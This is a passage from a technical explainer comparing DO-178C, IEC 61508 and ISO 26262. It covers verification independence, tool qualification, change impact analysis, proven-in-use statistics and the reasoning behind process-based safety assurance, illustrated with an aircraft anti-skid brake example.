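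ISO 26262 requires the strictest degree of independence for the review of the hazard analysis, even when the analysts conclude that the hazard needs no ASIL. This is sensible because a team that wrongly rated unintended braking as QM would otherwise also exempt itself from the review most likely to catch the mistake. The table in IEC 61508 has a similar effect because it bases the independence required for assessing the hazard analysis on the consequence instead of the SIL. DO-178C has no equivalent rule because the software level comes from a safety process outside the standard.

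### The three ladders together

Since the grades do not convert between standards, the table below compares the kinds of separation and shows where each standard first requires or recommends them. The IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 columns cover functional safety assessment, while the DO-178C column covers verification.

| The checker must be | DO-178C | IEC 61508 (2010) | ISO 26262 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
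| Someone other than the maker | Level B for 13 objectives, Level A for 25 | SIL 1 | ASIL B, as a recommendation |
| In another team, under another direct superior | No requirement | No such rung | ASIL C |
| In another department | No requirement | SIL 3, and some SIL 2 projects | ASIL D |
| In another organisation | No requirement | SIL 4, and some SIL 3 projects | No requirement |

DO-178C applies independence to many more individual items than the other two standards, although it looks the weakest in this comparison. At Level A, someone other than the author must check the requirements, design, code and tests. An ISO 26262 assessor at ASIL D has a stronger position in the company than these checkers, but may see the code only through samples and other people's reports. DO-178C projects can also rely on an aviation authority to examine the work from outside.

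A second person helps catch honest mistakes, and a separate management line helps the checker resist schedule pressure. LDRA describes the purpose of independence in DO-178C as preventing a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. A colleague with the same manager can catch such a misinterpretation. But an engineer whose manager will miss a deadline if a test fails has a reason to accept a doubtful result. I2 removes the shared direct superior, and I3 also separates the checker from the people who control the budget and the release. DO-178C deals with this pressure mainly through the authority it gives to quality assurance.

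Independence of method means that the checker works in a way that is unlikely to repeat the maker's mistakes. None of the three standards' independence scales requires it. Two people from different companies can have the same training, read the same ambiguous sentence and make the same mistake. Researchers have tested how often that happens in controlled experiments.

Automated development makes this gap more obvious. Suppose engineers build a model of the brake system, and one tool generates code from the model while another uses it to predict the correct test results. If the model has a plus sign where it needs a minus, the code and the expected results will contain the same error and match each other, even if different departments run the two tools. LDRA warns that code can match a modelled world and still have such "polarity issues" with the real one, and recommends additional checks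 against the requirements.

DO-178C provides some independence of method by forbidding the coder to write the low-level tests, so the tester must work out the expected result from the requirement. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 recommend a range of verification techniques, which has some of the same effect, but neither counts using a different technique as a degree of independence.

### The authority and the people who act for it

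In aviation, the certification authority reviews the work after the company's own checkers. The FAA traditionally divides its software reviews into four stages. In the planning review, which takes place before most of the development, it checks whether the team's plans, if followed, would satisfy DO-178C. In the development review, it examines requirements, design and code once about half of that material is ready, and in the verification review it does the same for tests and their results. In the final review, it examines the finished software and any problems that remain open. An early review can save a company from having to redo years of work done under an unacceptable plan.

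The reviewers rely on samples. For example, quality assurance records may contain only a statement that someone reviewed the plans. The FAA says its engineers should then check some of the plans themselves and compare their findings with the recorded conclusion. When a supplier writes the software, the developer may leave quality assurance to the supplier's staff, but the developer's own quality assurance staff must have evidence that they evaluated the supplier's staff.

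US law allows the FAA to delegate some of these checks to designees, who examine the evidence and make official findings of compliance on its behalf. Some designees are individual engineers, either independent consultants or employees of the company seeking approval. Large manufacturers can hold an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of their own employees do this work. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and can withdraw the authority.

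The argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's specialists often know the system and its technology better than the few government engineers available, and can look at the evidence as the work proceeds. The objection is that a designee employed by the manufacturer is independent of the people who did the work but not of the company, which pays the designee's salary and has a commercial interest in the finding. This weakness drew wide attention after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A US law passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve new members of the company units and prohibits the company from interfering with their work.

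A company can therefore satisfy all 30 independence objectives at Level A, and have its compliance confirmed on the government's behalf, without anyone outside the company examining a particular test. Whether that happens depends on which compliance checks the FAA does itself rather than delegating.

Cars in the United States have no equivalent outside review before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, which do not include ISO 26262. The I3 assessor may therefore be the most independent person to judge a safety case before customers drive the car, unless the carmaker or its supplier hires an outside assessor.

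### When a tool does the checking

A tool can take over part of the checker's job, for example by comparing code with a coding standard. If nobody verifies the tool's output, its mistakes could go unnoticed, so the team must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

DO-178B divided such tools into development tools and verification tools. Pothon explains that the names could mislead people about what a tool did, and that applying the rules for flight software to a tool on an office computer made little sense in places. DO-178C uses three criteria instead:

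- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses the result to drop or reduce some other verification or development work.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

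The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Which criterion applies to a tool depends on how the team uses it. Suppose an analyser shows that the brake software never divides by zero. If the analyser only replaces a reviewer's search for such divisions, criterion 3 applies. If the team also uses the result to justify leaving out tests or protective code, criterion 2 applies. Pothon describes verification as a series of filters, each catching some errors that the others miss. Under criterion 2, the team removes a filter and trusts the tool to make up for it, so the tool needs stronger evidence at Levels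 A and B.

For TQL-5, the team writes down what it needs the tool to do, installs it in the environment where the engineers will use it, and shows that its output meets those needs. The team does not need to know how the tool works inside. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions, more detail on its architecture, and verification against that description. If the vendor is unwilling or unable to supply this, the team may qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the tests or other work it had hoped to drop.

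People still have to check the checking tool. Holloway and Graydon show that even TQL-5 depends on an independent review of whether the team followed its plans for the tool. The FAA expects its engineers to confirm that the developer has chosen the right TQL.

The other two standards classify tools differently. IEC 61508 distinguishes tools that cannot affect the executable code or its verification, such as a text editor, tools that might miss a defect, and tools that might introduce one. ISO 26262 classifies a tool by the possible effect of its errors and the chance that someone will detect them. Even a tool that can introduce dangerous errors needs no qualification if later checks are very likely to find them. A carmaker can therefore either prove that a code generator is reliable or thoroughly check everything it generates.

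DO-178B allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. The FAA found this too narrow for some tools. Its guidance on DO-178B accepted tools whose output varied in ways the user could not control, if the variation did not affect the intended use and the team could show that the output was correct. For example, a test generator that picks different but equally valid input values on each run could qualify. The FAA kept the strict definition for tools that affect the final executable program.

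Under that reading, the developers of an AI code reviewer would have to show that it reliably finds the defects it is supposed to find. Making it repeat the same answer on every run would not help them show this, and it would not fail merely because it words its comments differently each time.

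## What the texts require: when a change voids earlier evidence

Even if independent checkers have examined every requirement and test of the brake software, their findings apply only to the baseline they examined. Aviation teams routinely change approved software because most of their projects are derivatives of existing systems, according to the textbook chapter *Software Reuse*.

DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 share a basic rule that after a change, the team must verify again whatever it changed and whatever the change affects. It may keep the earlier evidence for other parts only if an analysis shows that the change does not affect those parts.

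The second group, things affected but not changed, is harder to find. Suppose the brake software has an anti-skid function that reads a wheel's speed every 10 milliseconds and releases the brake when the wheel locks. The readings are noisy, so a filter smooths them by moving its output a fixed fraction k of the way towards each new reading. A separate lock detector declares the wheel locked when the filtered speed falls below 20% of its earlier value. The requirement is that it does so within 50 milliseconds.

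If the wheel stops abruptly, the filtered speed after n readings is (1 − k)ⁿ of its earlier value. With k at 0.5, it falls to 12.5% after three readings, so the detector responds within 30 milliseconds. Suppose the team lowers k to 0.4 because rough runways have been causing false alarms. The filtered speed is then still at 21.6% after three readings, so the detector needs a fourth and responds within 40 milliseconds. The lock detector's old timing results are now wrong, even though nobody has edited the detector itself.

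Evidence can also go out of date when other evidence it depends on changes. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) gives the example of a component's life test. The result is used in an analysis of how the component can fail, and that analysis is used in a fault tree for the whole system. A new life test therefore puts both analyses in doubt. The paper proposes storing each item of evidence with its version number, the versions of its inputs, the development phase that produced it and the clause of the standard that requires it. A program can then list the evidence that a change has made out of date, but only to the extent that the team has recorded the inputs.

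### DO-178C section 12.1 and older software

Section 12.1 of DO-178C covers previously developed software and distinguishes four situations:

- **Modified software (12.1.1).** The team reviews the safety assessment in light of the change, follows its consequences through the requirements, design and code, and verifies the affected areas again.
- **A different aircraft (12.1.2).** The team checks whether the new aircraft's safety assessment calls for the same software level and whether the software will do the same job.
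- **A different application or development environment (12.1.3).** The team analyses the effect of a new compiler, processor or neighbouring program.
- **Inadequate evidence (12.1.4).** If the old records fall short of what the new use needs, the team fills the gaps, for example by reconstructing missing requirements from the code.

Sections 12.1.5 and 12.1.6 apply configuration management and quality assurance to the reused software. These rules have changed little since DO-178B. The changes the FAA lists are a new instruction to evaluate unresolved problem reports, a warning that a different code generator or generator settings may alter the code, and more detail on changing the processor. After a processor change, the team should always expect to run at least a minimal set of tests with the software on its hardware.

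Much of the software now flying predates DO-178C. For programs approved under an earlier edition, the FAA sets out a procedure in Advisory Circular 20-115D:

1. The company examines the software's service record. It makes plans to resolve any safety-related problems, and corrects known faults in its development process before modifying or reusing the software.
2. It compares the old software level with the level that the new installation needs. If the old level is too low, the company upgrades the whole baseline, including its processes.
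3. If the software passes both checks and needs no modification, the original approval can serve for the new installation.
4. If the software does need modification, the company carries out a change impact analysis and the verification that the analysis calls for, and reports the results in its certification plan or final summary.
5. It checks whether any new or modified tools need qualification.
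6. It determines which edition applies to the change. It may keep the old one if it has maintained the plans, processes and development environment, has used any special methods with FAA acceptance, and does not intend to claim compliance with DO-178C. Otherwise it must bring all its processes up to DO-178C.

A company can therefore still modify a program under DO-178A, which dates from 1985. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers the same transition in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

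### Ten analyses and their warning signs

The circular says little about how to find the affected areas, but Chapter 11 of Order 8110.49, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), listed ten analyses for a team to carry out where they applied. It also noted that some products would need other analyses.

| Analysis | What the team has to find out |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, design, code and tests does the change touch? |
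| Memory margin | Does enough memory remain free? |
| Timing margin | Does every task still finish on time, with room to spare? |
| Data flow | Do components still exchange the right data? |
| Control flow | Do components still run each other as intended? |
| Input and output | Can the data links and hardware interfaces carry the load? |
| Development environment and process | Could a new compiler, setting or tool alter the product? |
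| Operational characteristics | Do changed gains, filters, limits or fault responses do any harm? |
| Certification maintenance requirements | Do mechanics need new or different mandatory checks? |
| Partitioning | Do the barriers between components still hold? |

The traceability analysis also identifies the tests to run again. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016) describes a tool that helps find these tests for programs in Ada, a language common in safety-critical work. The tool combines code analysis with records of what each test executed, which the team already collects to measure structural coverage. The results were promising but came from one modest-sized example.

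Chapter 11 also gave examples of changes that could endanger the aircraft. Some concerned the safety assessment or the crew, such as a higher software level, a changed warning or more work for the pilots. Four came with numbers:

- Less than 10% of the timing margin remains, or the margin is unpredictable.
- Less than 5% of the memory margin remains.
- Less than 5% of the input and output margin remains.
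- The team must redo more than 50% of the coverage analysis.

Suppose the brake task has 10 milliseconds to run and takes at most 8.7. A new compiler produces slower code that takes up to 9.2. The task still meets its deadline, but its margin has fallen from 13% to 8%, and another small addition could use up the rest. The FAA gave its figures as examples without explaining where they came from, so a margin of 11% does not prove safety.

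This text is no longer in force. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) cancelled the older order on 29 March 2018. It dropped chapters 5 to 16 on the grounds that the FAA had either removed their subjects or covered them in two advisory circulars, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69. AC 00-69 offers "best practices" that the FAA expressly does not intend as guidance.

AC 00-69 advises the team to identify the released baseline it is building on, summarise the changes, and list the problem reports it will correct and the functions it will add or activate. The team then considers eight kinds of change: software level, development or verification environment, processes, tools, hardware, configuration data, interfaces, and the requirements, design and code. For each kind that applies, the team describes the impact and the work needed to keep satisfying the standard.

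The newer list starts from what the team changed, while most of the ten analyses start from what might have gone wrong. AC 00-69 has no numerical warning signs, and its advice on impact analysis omits timing and memory margins. The cancelled chapter is still a useful checklist, but a company can no longer cite it as current FAA policy.

SAE International's ARP4754B, released in December 2023, covers whole aircraft and their systems and requires the team to place each element in one of four categories. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a tool vendor's guide, lists these as new, modified, affected, and both unmodified and unaffected, with different development assurance work for each. In the anti-skid example, the filter is modified, the lock detector is affected, and the code that formats maintenance messages is probably unmodified and unaffected. The separate "affected" category makes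 it harder to overlook the lock detector just because its file has not changed.

A component that a change affects but does not modify may need less work than a modified one. In a chapter on older systems, the cancelled FAA order said that a team might not have to measure structural coverage again inside such a component. The team still had to test the affected functions against their requirements and check the component's connections to other components.

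The FAA still formally recognises the previous revision, ARP4754A. Jama Software reports that, according to FAA documents from 2026, the existing circular addresses the required aspects of ARP4754B. It also reports that EASA has recognised ARP4754B in several documents of differing authority.

### Major and minor changes

Aviation authorities also use the impact analysis to classify a change as major or minor, which determines how involved they are in approving it. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect its airworthiness. Every other change is major. Under the cancelled FAA order, a company still had to document and verify a minor change, but could proceed without further oversight once the authority accepted the classification.

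The order ruled out deciding the matter by counting changed lines of code, and the anti-skid filter shows why. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the lock detector within its limit, but lowering it to 0.25 means the detector needs six readings, or 60 milliseconds, which violates its requirement. Both changes alter only one number. Rewriting 2,000 lines that format maintenance messages, by contrast, might not affect the brakes at all.

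The order's examples of changes that might be minor included new formatting for maintenance information and a new gain within a range that the company had already tested and won approval for. Earlier evidence can therefore make a later change easier. The team has grounds for calling the new value of k minor if the original tests covered every value from 0.4 to 0.6, but not if they covered only 0.5.

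EASA applies a similar test to software at Levels A and B whose failure effect is catastrophic, hazardous or major: any change to the executable code is a major change unless it only moves a parameter within a range the company has already verified. Moving software into or out of Levels A, B or C is also a major change, and so is a deep change to Level C code, such as re-engineering it for a new processor. The CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* contains the same criteria for the United Kingdom.

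Both authorities have added security to the list. A change that might let an intruder into the aircraft's systems is major if the company needs to reduce the risk of an unsafe condition. Examples include adding a data link between the aircraft's control systems and the airline's less protected information systems, and opening a network port on an approved system, which a programmer could do with one line of code.

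Aviation has found it harder to fit security into change impact analysis. *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* (2022), published by the US aerospace trade association AIA, compared DO-326A, the security process standard, with established practice. An ordinary impact analysis starts with the change and traces which areas it affects. DO-326A instead based the paperwork on how serious a successful attack on the product would be, whatever the company had changed. An older aircraft may never have had that assessment, so even a small change could require a security analysis extending far beyond the modified system. RTCA and EUROCAE took on the task of reconciling the two methods.

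In practice, a company and its evaluators often bargain over how much old evidence to keep. Practitioners interviewed for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), who worked with DO-178C or a security certification scheme, described arguments about how much had changed and how long it had been since the last evaluation. The study concludes that current certification practice is incompatible with frequent releases, which some software teams now produce daily or hourly.

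### A new use for unchanged code

A change in how software is used can cost it its approval, even if the code stays the same. The cancelled FAA order gave the example of an air data computer, which works out altitude and airspeed from air pressure. The computer was installed on piston-engined aircraft that fly below 14,500 feet, and a company then installed it on a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The order called for a fresh assessment under DO-178B because the computer's use had changed significantly.

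Air pressure at 50,000 feet is about a fifth of the pressure at 14,500 feet. The original tests may not have included pressures that low, and a calculation that was accurate enough at low altitude may be useless at 50,000 feet. A wrong airspeed could also be more dangerous in the jet, in which case the software level may be too low. The old results are still valid, but only for the original aircraft.

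Moving to a new type of aircraft did not void the approval by itself. If the use was not significantly different, the order let the original approval stand. Its rules for reusing evidence between projects required, among other things:

- unchanged evidence
- a software level no higher than before
- equivalent types and ranges of input
- the same target computer, used in the same way
- equivalent integration and system tests.

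The company also had to examine open problem reports, because a fault that hardly mattered in the old installation might matter in the new one.

Developers can plan for reuse from the start. Advisory Circular 20-148 (FAA, 2004) describes how a developer can gain acceptance for a reusable component, such as an operating system, and then claim full or partial credit for its evidence in later projects. If the credit is partial, the next team must supply the remaining evidence.

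### IEC 61508: modification by SIL

Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3, nobody may modify the software without an authorised request that gives the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. The team then analyses the impact on functional safety and decides whether the change requires a new hazard and risk analysis and which development phases the team must repeat.

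If the change affects functional safety, the team returns to the earliest phase involved and works forward again. Correcting a wrong constant in the code may require returning only to coding, but correcting a mistaken safety requirement means returning to the specification and then working through the design, code and tests again. The team plans the work, including who is competent to do it and how much to test, and records the result.

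The standard grades the amount of rechecking by SIL:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify changed modules again | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Verify affected modules again | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
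| Validate the complete system again | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Regression validation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The last two rows are alternatives. A SIL 1 team might verify the changed filter again and repeat a selection of system tests. A SIL 3 team should also verify the lock detector, and can either validate the whole system again or run a regression set. Unlike complete revalidation, a regression set relies on a correct impact analysis. If the analysts overlook the lock detector, they may leave out the test that would expose the delay.

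The draft third edition keeps a separate clause on software modification. IEC has added a binding annex on confidence in off-line support tools, which include compilers.

### ISO 26262: changed items and proven use

In ISO 26262, an item is a system or group of systems that provides a vehicle-level function. Part 2 of the 2018 edition requires an impact analysis at the start of a project to establish whether the item is new, a modification of an existing item, or an existing item in a modified environment. The team then identifies what has changed, how the changes affect functional safety, and which earlier documents and results need attention.

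The third possibility is the automotive counterpart of the air data computer. If a carmaker moves an unchanged brake controller from a family car to a delivery van, the weight, load and driving pattern change. Drivers may meet a dangerous situation more often or find it harder to control, which may raise the ASIL. When a team reuses a single element, such as a software component, Part 2 also requires an analysis of whether it can meet the safety requirements of its new item.

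Part 8 governs changes after that. Every change request needs an identifier, a date, a reason, an exact description and the configuration it applies to. The team analyses the possible effect on safety and lists the documents and parties involved, which matters when a supplier writes the software. Authorised people then accept, reject or postpone the request. If an accepted change affects safety, the company must update the functional safety assessment and the relevant confirmation reviews before it releases the item.

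A company that lacks full development evidence for an older component can sometimes make a "proven in use" argument instead. The component must be identical to one already on the road, or very nearly so, and work under the same or very similar conditions. The company counts observable incidents, meaning reported failures that the component caused and that could have violated a safety goal. Part 8 sets these limits:

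| ASIL | Highest incident rate per hour | Service hours needed with no incident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| B | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |

The requirement of 1.2 billion hours without an incident corresponds to 70% statistical confidence. If ASIL D incidents happened once per billion hours on average, the chance of seeing none in 1.2 billion hours would be e^(−1.2), or about 30%. At a higher rate, the chance would be lower. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would take three years to accumulate these hours, and one incident would roughly double the requirement to 2.4 billion.

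These figures depend on drivers and garages reporting the failures and on someone tracing them to the component. They also apply only to the version that was on the road. If the company has modified the component since, it must analyse the differences, and it is hard to determine how much statistical confidence remains.

IEC 61508 also accepts proven-in-use arguments for elements that have a restricted, clearly specified function and documented operation under comparable conditions. DO-178C calls this product service history and has no table of required operating hours. A company must show that the history is relevant and sufficient, and must account for the problems that occurred during it. The FAA advises its engineers to bring in technical specialists whenever a company relies on service history.

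### A filter constant and a compiler upgrade

The table below applies the DO-178C rules to the anti-skid software, assuming Level A. One team lowers k from 0.5 to 0.4, a value it has not tested. Another installs a new compiler version without changing the source code. "Rerun" means the old test or analysis is still suitable but the team needs a new result. "Discard" means the old item is wrong and the team must replace it.

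| Evidence | New filter constant | New compiler version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Rerun the part on anti-skid delay | Keep if the software still meets its requirements |
| Review of the 50-millisecond requirement | Keep | Keep |
| Low-level requirement giving k, and its review | Discard | Keep |
| Source code reviews | Rerun for the filter, keep the rest | Keep, after checking for code that relies on the old compiler's behaviour |
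| Filter tests | Discard the expected values that depend on k | Rerun |
| Lock detector tests | Rerun | Rerun |
| Tests of unrelated functions | Keep if data and control flow analysis finds no connection | Rerun |
| Structural coverage | Rerun for the filter and wherever tests changed | Rerun |
| Worst-case running time and memory use | Keep if the instructions are otherwise identical | Rerun |
| Level A check for code that the compiler added | Keep if only the constant differs | Discard |
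| Evidence for the compiler's run-time library | Keep | Discard for any part of the library that changed |
| Qualification of the coverage tool | Keep | Keep only if it covers use with the new compiler |

The new filter constant is meant to change the software's behaviour, so the team has to reconsider requirements and expected results, but most of the program stays the same. The compiler upgrade is not meant to change behaviour, but it may alter instructions anywhere in the program, as retraining can alter weights throughout a machine-learning model. After the upgrade, most evidence about the requirements and source code remains valid, but evidence from running the program does not.

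According to *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation standards, DO-178C warns that a new compiler version, or even a different compiler option, can invalidate earlier tests and coverage analyses. A compiler becomes acceptable for one product once the team has met the verification objectives for the code it produced. DO-178C does not require the compiler to be certified. The team must therefore check the new version's output even if the old version's output met the objectives. Library routines that the compiler supplies may also become part of the airborne software, and they must then meet the same objectives as the rest of it.

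The team may avoid most of the reruns by comparing the two executables. If they are identical byte for byte, the old test results apply to the new program too. The cancelled FAA order accepted this kind of reasoning when a company could show that a different development environment produced identical results. If the files differ, even in a few places, the team has to explain each difference or rerun the tests.

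A team that needs both changes is better off making them one at a time. It can first rebuild the unchanged source with the new compiler, run the existing tests and freeze the result as a baseline. If the team then changes k and the lock detector responds late, the compiler is unlikely to be the cause.

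## Theory: why records of process might show safety

Tests show how software behaves in the cases someone thought to try. No practical amount of testing can show that software meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures, about one per billion flight hours. The standards therefore also require records of how the team worked, which raises the question of why such records should count as evidence of safety.

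### Why testing alone cannot do the job

The arithmetic behind ISO 26262's 1.2 billion service hours also applies to testing. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence, instead of 70%, that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the test must be long enough that a program failing at that rate would have only a 0.05 chance of passing. This takes about three billion hours, or 342,000 years on one computer. If the program fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each carrying passengers for 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate three billion hours.

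Running many copies at once does not shorten testing enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and they could rarely afford more than ten.

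Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six successive versions. But a program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the target. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

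A designer might instead run two separately written programs side by side. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli reply that this calculation assumes independence, which nobody can confirm by experiment at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered informal arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that an assessor can justify a higher level of reliability by combining different kinds of evidence, but not one high enough to meet the most demanding targets.

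Testing works much better for modest targets, especially in systems that act only occasionally. If a reactor shutdown system passes about 4,600 randomly chosen demands without failing, the tester can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which is the threshold for SIL 3. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* explains that this kind of calculation assumes the tester recognises every failure and each demand is as likely in the tests as in real use. The usual calculation also assumes that failures on different demands are independent. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can make the claim dangerously optimistic.

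According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but notes that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

### The argument inside DO-178C

DO-178C gives few reasons for its objectives, so Holloway and Graydon wrote an assurance case for the FAA that sets out the standard's implied reasoning. An assurance case is like a safety case but can concern any property of a system. The main conclusion of this one is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. At Level D, they support this conclusion by claiming that the high-level requirements properly develop the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements.

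Both claims are about correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements specify. Correct software can still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong. Aviation can use correctness as a proxy for safety only because a separate safety process is supposed to supply every requirement needed for safety, set the right software level and examine any derived requirements the software team adds.

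Many of the other objectives concern how far an assessor should trust the evidence of correctness. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an earlier paper from the same project, Holloway gave a preliminary classification of the 71 objectives for Level A, with 21 in the main argument about correctness, 36 in a supporting argument about confidence, and the other 14 treated as context. Statement coverage is one of the 36. A program can be correct even if the tests never ran half of its statements, but an assessor would have less reason to believe that it is correct.

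Records of process therefore support safety indirectly. They give an assessor reason to trust the evidence that the software meets its requirements, but the safety process has to provide reason to trust the requirements themselves.

Holloway and Graydon drew six observations from the completed argument:

1. DO-178C depends on the separate safety process. As software takes over more functions, keeping the two processes separate may become impractical.
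2. The argument also depends on good system requirements. Software developers in some other industries write their own, and DO-178C alone would serve them poorly.
3. The records have to be trustworthy. DO-178C lists completeness among the qualities that they should have, but no objective specifically requires a team to show that its high-level or low-level requirements are complete.
4. The reasons for individual objectives are hard to find.
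5. Nobody can judge in the abstract whether the objectives are sufficient. The answer depends on a project's actual requirements and test results, which supports the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products.
6. An alternative route to approval based on assurance cases seems feasible. The FAA was already drafting a small set of "overarching properties" that could replace the detailed objectives for companies that chose this route.

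The fourth observation is the most awkward for anyone who wants to use the objectives elsewhere. Holloway and Graydon chose not to guess at reasons that the official documents did not give, so in many steps of their argument they assert that meeting certain objectives is enough without explaining why. They suspect that the lack of reasons in the documents is partly why companies report different treatment from different assessors.

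The official rationale for DO-178C, given in a separate document, does not fill the gap. Holloway reports in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that it justifies statement coverage at Level C by stating that the committee deemed it satisfactory. It explains the choice of MC/DC more fully. The committee wanted Level A teams to explore every logical expression fully but recognised that this was impractical, so it compromised on a method adapted from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had already applied to software. For ordinary software engineering practices, the rationale refers readers to the public literature.

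An engineer who does not know why an objective works cannot tell whether it will still work on a different kind of system.

### Explicit arguments or fixed objectives

Supporters of assurance cases want each team to write down its reasoning so that others can challenge it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of a team that argues that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument assumes that no other operating mode exists. Once the team states this assumption, a reviewer of the brake software can ask which mode covers an aircraft that bounces on landing. A team that only has to complete a list of objectives might never face that question.

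Rushby objects to fixed objectives mainly because they come from experience with earlier systems and may not anticipate the hazards of new ones. They can also hold back better methods of checking. DO-178C allows a team to propose an alternative method if it can explain why the method will meet the objectives. But Rushby notes that this is difficult because the standard gives no explicit rationale for its own methods.

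Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed reviewing these arguments in four steps, which Holloway and Graydon summarise. The reviewer identifies the main parts of the case, looks for errors in its structure, checks whether it has the right amount of detail and finally assesses how strong the argument is.

The last step is the hardest. Rushby favours assurance cases but concedes that there is no generally accepted way to assess arguments whose evidence supports a conclusion without proving it. Reviewers are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Common graphical notations do not fully solve the problem, because they do not define exactly what some elements, such as assumptions, mean.

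These weaknesses strengthen the case for fixed objectives. A fixed list makes it harder to hide the gaps in a weak argument behind good writing. If the brake team has no test for a lost sensor signal, the trace matrix contains an empty cell, whereas a persuasive narrative might omit the subject. A common list also lets an authority compare projects and apply what it learns from one to the next, although differences between assessors make the comparison less reliable than it looks.

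The strongest argument for the list is the safety record of commercial aircraft software. Shortly after DO-178C appeared, Holloway wrote that investigators had attributed no fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Holloway also credited software-intensive warning systems with nearly eliminating accidents in which crews fly a working aircraft into the ground. Rushby likewise knew of no serious incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which are outside the scope of DO-178C. Both wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

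This record is good evidence that aviation's whole system of assurance has worked, but weaker evidence for the list itself. Aircraft also have backup systems, trained crews and an authority that examines the work, and there is a lack of field studies that separate the effect of a standard from these factors. The National Academies, which advise the US government, also warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

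A company can use both approaches. ISO 26262 already combines prescribed work with a safety case. For a new kind of system, it would be sensible to keep fixed objectives as a minimum and require an explicit argument wherever the system differs from those the objectives are based on.

### How much confidence survives a change

Strictly speaking, a record of safe operation, like a proven-in-use claim, applies only to the version that produced it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) suggest in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 may enforce this too rigidly. A small change can greatly reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record should still count as some evidence that the new version is safe.

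They work out how much with a form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors can justify. The conservative version needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a new version that is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, its expected probability of failure is at most 0.001. If the assessor is only 90% certain, the worst case is a 10% chance that the new version fails on every demand. The expected probability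 of failure is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1, which is 100 times higher.

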